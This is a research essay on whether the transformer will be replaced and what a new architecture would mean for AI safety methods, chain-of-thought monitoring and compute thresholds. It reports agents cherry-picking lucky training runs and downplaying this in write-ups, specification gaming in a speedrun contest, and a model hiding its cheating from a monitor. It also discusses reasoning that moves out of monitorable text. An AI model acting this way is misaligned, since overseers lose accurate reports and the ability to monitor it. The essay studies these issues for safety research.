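Only expert systems can test the upkeep signal, because learned systems have no rules to maintain. The effort needed to write the rules was also visible early. According to *ARPA and SCI*, the medical expert system MYCIN took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules in the early 1970s, or about 24 per person-year. The military planners of 1983 wanted systems with 30,000 rules. Before the programme began, a planner could have calculated that one such system would take about 1,260 person-years at MYCIN's rate.

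How much an architecture improves with more compute is a good signal in theory, but its record here consists of two results, both from tests that Tay and colleagues published in 2022. The result for the transformer was correct. The result for linear attention was misleading because the tests covered only an early version of it.

Dubach makes a more recent argument from proof in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. He expects a successor to the transformer partly because Duman Keles and colleagues proved that the computation required for attention must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is wrong. He also notes that a model with 70 billion weights needs about 320 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a million tokens. These are good reasons to expect developers to replace attention in most layers, as several have done, but weaker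 reasons to expect a completely different design. The proof doesn't apply to a model that gives up exact attention in some layers.

### The Bitter Lesson as a rule

The best-known rule for choosing between approaches is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton, 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*). Sutton argues that the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power is available, and methods that can use it perform better. Sutton also advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering how the world works, and to leave out their own ideas about things like space and objects.

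The rule fits expert systems, Cyc and hand-designed image features, but Sutton already knew about all of these when he wrote the essay in 2019. Capsule networks are a fairer test because no one knew then whether they would succeed. Their design built in ideas about parts, wholes and position, and they failed on large images.

Sutton's rule helps much less when both methods are general. The LSTM and the transformer both learn from raw text and improve with more computation. The rule favours the transformer only if "leverage" means gaining more from each extra operation, and someone would have had to measure that gain. The rule also doesn't help with today's choice between full attention, sparse attention and recurrent layers.

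Its wording also makes it hard to refute. "Ultimately" sets no deadline, so someone who bet on neural networks in 1995 could have spent the next 17 years saying they were about to win. "General" has no clear boundary. Convolutional networks build in human knowledge about images, namely that the same small pattern can appear anywhere in a picture, yet people count their 2012 victory as support for the rule. The mathematician Cook, in *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, notes that Sutton's opening sentence doesn't say what general methods are more effective than. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the lesson stops applying and suggests that problems beyond that point may teach a different one.

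Two studies have tried to check the rule against data. According to *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, one study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, the main computer vision conference, found "a strong adherence" to the rule's principles. That shows which way researchers moved, but they may have been following fashion. The other study is better evidence because it compared the two kinds of method directly. It found that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, general techniques for keeping training stable did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for the field.

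A falsifiable version of the rule is that if two designs have equal error at a small size, the one with less built-in knowledge will have lower error at a large size. The lightweight convolution that Tay and colleagues tested has more built-in knowledge than the transformer, because it assumes that nearby words matter most. Its smallest version almost matched the smallest transformer, but its largest did much worse than the largest transformer. This result fits the stricter rule, but one pair of designs is weak evidence.

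### The Rush–Frankle wager

Jackel and Vapnik made a bet about neural networks in 1995, and two researchers have made a similar one about the transformer. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art ..." in "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, took the yes side, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, took the no side.

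Rush explained the bet in an October 2022 podcast interview with Potts (2022). He had become interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. He had also given a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important in the core design was different. But he already expected to lose. Laboratories plan very large training runs years ahead, he said, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. He also described a loop in which chipmakers build for the transformer, which makes other architectures harder to explore. In his view, the bet was as much about how scientists behave as about language processing.

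Metaculus, a site that collects and scores people's probability estimates, has a question (number 16179) on the same proposition. It opened in May 2024 and closes on 31 December 2026. Manifold, where people trade with play money, also has a market on the proposition.

| Date | Site | Chance of yes | People taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
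| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

The two Manifold figures come from mirrors of the site. Someone who believed the 98% forecast could have bought yes shares on Manifold at 64% and expected a profit of about 53%, but only in play money, which may be why nobody closed the gap. The 98% forecast will have a squared error of 0.0004 if the answer is yes and 0.96 if it is no, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 for the 64% forecast.

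Traders also disagree about what the proposition means. One reported that Rush told them mixture-of-experts models count as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked whether hybrids such as Jamba count, which the proposition doesn't settle. In the interview, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model made of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 69 recurrent layers and 24 sparse-attention layers, counts as a transformer depends on the definition. A related Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the combining of information between tokens. K3.1 Pro qualifies because its recurrent layers are a form of linear attention. If linear attention were excluded, only 26% of its layers would count. Mamba-2 layers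 use nearly the same formula but come from control theory, so a judge could accept or reject them because of their history.

Other markets have different rules, so questions with very similar titles could resolve differently for the same model. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires self-attention at the model's core and leaves the choice of model to one person's judgement. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves to yes if the result is too close to call, which favours the transformer.

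The problem is worse for closed models, because the companies with the leading ones don't publish enough detail for a judge to count their layers. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 30% chance that the leading model has mostly recurrent layers, and a 20% chance that a judge would refuse to call such a model transformer-like. These two doubts alone lower the chance of a yes to 94%, so a forecast of 98% requires more confidence about the wording.

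The wager still looks very likely to resolve yes. A no would probably require proof that the leading models are unlike transformers, which only their developers could supply. Rush could lose even though he was partly right about the technology, because S4 led to Mamba, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models now rely largely on Mamba-2 layers.

### A survey that nobody can score

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked researchers whether scaling up current AI approaches was likely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report, and 475 people answered the survey. Scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI according to 76% of respondents (TechSpot, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*). Among respondents, 67% came from universities, 53% came from North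 America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*), and 19% worked in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

With 475 answers, the figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. The choice of respondents matters more. Academics can rarely train very large models, so they may know less about what scaling achieves, but they also have a smaller financial stake in it than companies do.

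People often cite the 76% figure as a forecast that language models will fail, but the question covered all current approaches. It also set no date and asked for no probability, so no outcome could prove the 76% wrong. Someone could expect AGI to need new training methods and still expect those methods to run on a transformer. The survey also predates the AI proofs of 2026, so respondents might now answer differently.

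### What past forecasts show

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked up many earlier forecasts of human-level AI in their original context and found that people often exaggerate how wild the forecasts were. Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would, within 20 years, be able to do any work a man can do appeared in a passage about which jobs people would keep. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having promised this.

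Some forecasts were too optimistic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 59% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 50 years, including 27% who expected it within 20. Computers had not reached that level by 2022.

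Muehlhauser warns against reading much into patterns in these forecasts. Forecasters who talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, and 46 of the 65 individual predictions in one widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Most of these people predicted when AI would arrive, and few predicted which design would succeed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closest. In 1961 he suggested that recognizing patterns might require a new type of computer, in which no single component carries out a simple, easily described function. In 1963 he called research on simulated nerve networks important in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He was right about the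 promise and the delay, but progress came from a better training method, more data and faster machines rather than from brain research.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also did well. In 1965 he argued that the symbolic methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, his views would have ended up closer to Shannon's than to Simon's, but he admits that he can't really know this because he read Dreyfus 50 years later. Dreyfus's arguments against symbolic AI were still of limited use to forecasters, who could not learn from them what to back in its place.

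### A base rate from age alone

With so few past cases, a forecaster might start from the transformer's age. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its current age. The rule assumes that we are observing the thing at a random moment in its lifetime.

There is then a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of the period, between 25% and 75% of the way through. The transformer is nine years old. If that is 75% of its reign, the total is 12 years and three remain. If it is 25%, the total is 36 years and 27 remain. The rule therefore gives even odds that the transformer will dominate for between 3 and 27 more years, with a 25% chance of less and a 25% chance of more. In general, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

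9 ÷ (9 + t)

which is 90% for one year and 64% for five.

Support vector machines were prominent from about 1995 to 2012, so nine years in, they had eight years left, which falls within the interval. But the interval is so wide that one success is almost no evidence that the method works.

The rule is weak because it uses nothing people know about the transformer except its age. The starting date is also uncertain, since the transformer appeared in 2017 but took a year or two to become dominant. If "transformer" means only a model with full attention in every layer, its dominance may already be ending.

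The forecast depends even more on whether we measure time in years or in research done. Gott's rule uses years, but a successor depends on research, and far more people and computers work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose research effort has doubled every two years and continues to do so. If we apply the rule to the total amount of research since 2017 instead, the middle range shrinks from 3–27 years to about 0.8–3.9 years. The rule doesn't specify which measure to use, but it is still a useful check on claims that a change is certain within a year or impossible for a generation.

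### What a successor would do to timelines

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend line, and some trend lines include gains from past changes of architecture. Suppose that better methods made training 10,000 times more efficient over ten years, and that a factor of 100 came from one new architecture. The average gain is then about 2.5-fold a year. Extending that rate assumes another jump of the same size in the next ten years, so adding a bonus for a new architecture would count the jump twice. A forecaster who expects no successor should leave out the jump and use about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a further 1,000-fold gain would take 15 years instead of 7.5.

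A trend that covers only transformers contains no such jump. It could jump if a much better design appeared, or flatten if the transformer reached a limit.

A forecast can also depend on a single design. Suppose someone is sure that the transformer can't reach human-level AI, but thinks a successor has a 40% chance of arriving by 2032 and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI by that date. The overall chance is then 20%. If the person also gives the transformer a 30% chance of getting there without a successor, the total rises to 44%, assuming the two routes are independent. In this example, the forecast depends more on the chance given to the transformer than on when the successor arrives.

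The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relies mainly on trends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a model that converts progress into effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. A new architecture fits easily into such a model if it has the same effect as adding chips. It fits less well if its gain depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, or if it makes possible something that no amount of extra compute could.

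In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI. They now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

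The main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The update combines several methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
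| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on an index of ability | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, restricted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods takes the models' architecture into account. A successor would affect the forecasts only by changing the rate of progress, so they are robust to a gradual switch such as the one to hybrids. Their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on the same recent acceleration and much of the data comes from one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He also notes that METR's estimate could plausibly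 be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and that Anthropic had redacted some of the material.

The project grades its own predictions, which few forecasters do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied three months later. The team had thus overestimated progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026. Its forecasts can shift by a year or more within a few months without any change of architecture.

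### Whether AI will speed up the search

If AI can do AI research, it might find the transformer's successor sooner than people would. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the closest public test so far, an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

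By a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its technique made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which made their methods look better than they were, and they played down or left out this step in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training did better but still did not match the original.

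Finding a new architecture is harder in at least one way. The agents in this experiment started with a trained model and a strong method to improve on, whereas a new architecture usually has to be trained from random weights and shown to work at several sizes. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 3,000 GPU-hours provide about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough for about 26 training runs of the size that Zhao and colleagues used to test changes to the transformer. An agent could screen two dozen ideas with that much compute, but it could not find out whether the best one still worked in a model a thousand times larger, a question on which MiniMax's small tests misled experienced people.

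Other evidence suggests that agents are better at engineering than at research. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models had 12 hours and powerful GPUs for each of 25 machine learning research problems, and all five fell below the target. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper written entirely by AI passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. Agents do better when the goal is a single number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Fable 5 did very well, partly by exploiting the rules.

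These results may underestimate what the models can do. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of reasoning puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the testers let it keep its private reasoning and summarised old steps instead of deleting them. A similar change might have helped the agents in Epoch AI's experiment.

Companies already use AI for much of the work around new ideas. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Automating this incremental work would strengthen the transformer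 at first, because agents could improve its parts faster than anyone could develop a rival. But agents that write fast GPU code would also make unusual designs much easier to try, and the lack of such code has held back several of them.

Epoch AI's method could be adapted to test architecture search directly. The researchers could take a model whose training data ended before October 2025, when Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention, and give it Gated DeltaNet as a starting point. They could then check whether it comes up with a separate forgetting rate for each row of the memory, or something better. But a model with such old training data would be much weaker than today's best models.

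## What a new architecture would change for safety research

Forecasters can't predict when something will replace the transformer, but safety researchers can already work out which of their methods would still apply. A method carries over if the new system still has whatever researchers use the method to examine.

### What safety methods assume

Some safety methods only require observing how a system behaves. Testers set it tasks, try to provoke harmful answers and judge what it does. Audits before release often work this way. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists these audits, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents as the main parts of oversight.

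Other methods need access to activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features". Only a few of its many features are active at a time, so people can try to label what each one responds to.

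Researchers use a narrower group of methods to study attention heads. They use a head's attention weights to see which earlier tokens it draws on, and they trace how several heads together produce an answer. Finally, chain-of-thought monitoring relies on reasoning written as text, which a second AI system reads to flag signs of misbehaviour.

| What the method needs | Examples | Likely effect of a new architecture |
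|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tests, audits | Still works, but old tests may miss new abilities |
| Activations | Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders | Needs fitting again, and sometimes redesign |
| Attention layers | Analysis of attention heads | Covers only the attention layers that remain |
| Reasoning written as text | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Weakens or fails if the reasoning stays in the activations |

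### How expert systems were checked

The move from hand-written rules to neural networks is a precedent. In 1982 Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on cancer treatment. The program listed the possible combinations of conditions and looked for any that no rule covered or on which two rules disagreed.

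Such a check could have caught the mistake in the earlier disk-drive example, where one rule allowed 16 drives per adaptor and another only eight. When a ninth drive is unconnected, the first rule doesn't add a new adaptor and the second doesn't connect the drive to the old one. The table would show that no rule applies to this case, without anyone having to run an order.

Developers also tested how their systems behaved. In a 1979 study, eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which came from doctors and which from MYCIN, a medical expert system. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with at most 62.5% of any doctor's.

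Researchers could repeat the MYCIN study almost unchanged with a language model, but they couldn't apply the ONCOCIN check to a neural network, which has no written rules to examine. The ONCOCIN check was also more thorough, since it could cover every combination of conditions instead of ten patients. Moving from one neural network architecture to another is a much smaller change than moving from rule-based systems to neural networks, so more of today's methods should still work.

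### Probes and steering on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods designed for transformers on two recurrent families, Mamba and RWKV. The closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

To steer a model, the researchers collected multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as agreeing to be modified. They averaged the model's activations over answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model ran. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. In both models, it had almost no effect on several behaviours, including flattering the user.

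Researchers can intervene on a recurrent model's state as well as its activations. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference between RWKV's state after "Use French" and after "Write in English". When they added half of that difference to the state just before the model's reply, the model wrote a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the activations together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the activations already alters the state.

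The tuned lens reads a model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. It trains a small correction for each layer, then applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a prediction. The guesses improved with each layer in both recurrent families, as they do in transformers. The method depends on each layer adding its result to a running total, which all these models do. Kimi K3 partly replaces that total with attention across earlier layers, so the lens might need more rework for K3 than for Mamba. The lens shows information that someone can recover from the activations, but the model may not be using that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out about the simpler version of the lens.

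In the most safety-relevant test, which was about hidden knowledge, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They fitted probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could still find the right answer on hard Bob questions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six types of probe, the average was about 0.74 for Mamba and 0.70 for the transformer. The transformer average uses 0.71 for one probe, which is the mean of its results by task, because the 0.52 in the paper's summary looks like a copying error. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes did no better than chance in either model. A detector for when a model had switched from Alice to Bob did slightly worse on Mamba, at about 0.80 compared with 0.83.

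These methods carried over with little change, but they were not very strong to begin with. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace how a computation moves from one part of a model to another, which is where recurrent models differ most from transformers.

### Features, and tools that needed rework

Labels and warning signs found in one architecture might help with the next if both learn the same features. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoder features from a small Mamba model and a small transformer on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, the researchers searched 32,768 transformer features for the one active on the most similar set of tokens. They measured similarity by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the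 number on which at least one was.

The study reports that 99.98% of the Mamba features are "aligned", but a feature counts as aligned if its best match scores above 0.35, and the highest score was 0.41. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens and share 52 of them score 52 ÷ 148, or 0.35, so a pair can count as aligned even though each feature is inactive on nearly half of the other's tokens. The study also has no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33. Features are supposed to be active much less often than that, but without a baseline, the 99.98% can't show that the two models learned the same concepts.

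In one of the study's examples, a transformer feature responded only to line breaks after times in tables. The best-matching Mamba feature responded to those times, but also to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in phrases like "K-12" and some capital letters in foreign words. One pair of features can't show how common such mixing is, but if a fixed-size state often forces unrelated things into one feature, the features of recurrent models will be harder to label.

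Other tools needed new mathematics. Relevance propagation works backwards from a model's output, dividing credit for that output among the inputs. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of image models, describes earlier work that had to change the method's rules for three parts of Mamba, including its state update and the gate that multiplies the result. *X-VMamba* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) instead introduces a method for state-space models that uses control theory to measure how strongly each part of the input affects the state. In a transformer, an attention head's weights give a similar measure directly.

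Practical benefits have come more slowly. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that interpretability research has led to few improvements in state-space models, while transformers have many effective steering methods. Researchers have spent far more effort on transformers, so this difference doesn't prove that state-space models are harder to steer.

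### Hybrids and the study of attention heads

In a hybrid model, analyzing attention heads covers only some of the layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, measured how much the other layers matter by switching parts off in two small models. Falcon-H1-0.5B gives the cleaner comparison because each of its 36 blocks has an attention path and a Mamba-2 path side by side. Removing attention raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 5.6 to 17.7, while removing the Mamba-2 paths raised it to 295.

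Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 linear-attention layers and six full-attention layers. Switching off the six full-attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, and switching off the 18 linear-attention layers raised it to about 268,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second test removed three times as many layers, along with the feed-forward part of each.

Both models also fell to about chance on MMLU when either kind of layer was missing, so a researcher who could explain every attention head still could not explain much of what these hybrids compute. The experiment measured which parts matter but did not test whether safety tools work on them, and both models are far smaller than K3.

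### Why reasoning passes through text

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on how information moves through a transformer. Attention can carry information from an earlier token to a later one, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. Information in a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters the bottom layer as new input.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A task with 6,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs about 100 passes through the network, so the model has to write about 100 tokens along the way. The theorems about transformers describe this same limit on depth.

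For hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the externalized reasoning property. People can understand the chain of thought by default because models learned language from human writing. Models tend to write out some reasoning even when a task doesn't require it, but this habit is a weaker basis for safety because training could remove it.

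Monitoring a model's written reasoning can miss harmful behavior. The text may leave out the incriminating part, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. Training that rewards only the final answer could also lead a model to use words in ways that people can't follow. Still, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

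Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concluded that developers should measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them before adopting a new architecture. They did not ask developers to preserve written reasoning in every case, since some training that shapes the reasoning directly might make models safer overall, even if it makes their reasoning a less reliable record.

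### Loops and latent reasoning

Researchers can remove the limit on depth in at least two ways. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to feed its final activations straight back in as the next input instead of producing a token, so a stretch of reasoning never becomes text. The activations also carry much more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 4,200 times as many.

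In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that repeats layers instead. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that it runs many times, and two at the end. With 32 repeats, it stores eight layers but runs 132 in sequence. Such a model, called a looped or recurrent-depth transformer, still writes text but needs less of it. At one step per layer, the 6,000-step task would take about 46 tokens instead of 100.

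Other departures from the transformer affect the limit on hidden serial work differently. An LSTM passes its state from token to token, so the amount of hidden serial work it can do grows with the length of the text it reads. The linear recurrent layers in today's hybrids loosen the limit less, because their updates are kept simple enough to train in parallel. In the usual kind of text diffusion model, only the words filled in so far pass from one round to the next. A monitor could read those drafts, but they are drafts of an answer and might contain no reasoning. Probes should still work on the model's underlying network, which is usually a transformer, although researchers may have to fit them separately for early and late rounds.

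Some companies present latent reasoning as an advantage. Pathway's BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights, reasons without words and solves visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the company's claim that the model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026, *What Comes After Transformers?*) that putting thoughts into words is not the best way to reason. She is promoting her own product, and words may help little with puzzles about shapes. But large savings would give any company a reason to accept less readable models.

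### Deployed models in late 2026

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on one anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report is true, Astra's use of recurrent depth "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

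Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, did not deny the report but said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the task that took 100 written tokens at GPT-4's depth would take at least 50 at Astra's, so long reasoning would still have to appear as text. But tasks with up to twice as many steps could fit between one token and the next. Hashim also reports a worry that if one company gives up some monitorability for performance, it will be easier for others to give up more.

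The measurements show a decline in monitorability. Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI did at least publish the result, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes a chapter to monitorability, including an outside evaluation by UK AISI, much as Korbak and colleagues had asked.

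The decline may have causes other than loops. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied what lets a model reason without writing and what lets it control the content of its chain of thought (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, but so did lower perplexity in the base model. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as the models become more intelligent.

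draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It implies that an ordinary transformer would also need less written reasoning as it improved. A new architecture could speed up the loss of monitorability, but keeping the old one would not prevent it.

On December 2, UK AISI reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute says its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

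Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer at the same time. The net effect depends on how often models misbehave and how often monitors catch them. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of cases, misbehavior goes unnoticed in 0.1% of tasks. If its successor misbehaves in only 0.3% of tasks but the monitor catches 60% of cases, that share rises slightly, to 0.12%.

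### Training for readable reasoning

Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought makes its final output easier to predict than the prompt alone does. They also penalize the model for changing which output a given piece of reasoning leads to, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

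Researchers first trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. An AI judge rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

A harder test used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating. Both models are ordinary transformers, so the results don't show what would happen with a looped one.

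*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for how readable and complete a model's reasoning is, but advises against using them as training rewards because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues used such scores to evaluate their models, which they trained with a different reward.

If reasoning does move out of text, developers will need another basis for their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate the hidden reasoning into text. A fluent translation could still be wrong, so researchers would have to check it against the system's activations and behaviour. They would then have to use probes and similar tools to learn much of what they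 now learn by reading, which would be difficult because those tools have had modest results.

### Compute thresholds

A new architecture would also affect regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

Suppose a transformer needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of ability, and a new architecture brings a compute-equivalent gain of ten. A model with the new architecture reaches the same ability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the threshold of 10^25, so the presumption no longer applies to it. The same is true at every level of ability that a transformer needs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to reach.

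Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover the new models again, but it would also cover a transformer trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only as capable as a new model trained with 2 × 10^23. Setting separate thresholds for each architecture would require agreement on the ratio of compute they need to reach the same capability. If the new architecture's advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM may have, that ratio would change with the amount of compute.

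A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful even with gradual progress. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a tenfold gain takes about 2.1 years. A new architecture could bring the same gain within months. The EU AI Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. Designation depends largely on behaviour, so it would work for any architecture, but somebody has to notice the model and test it first.

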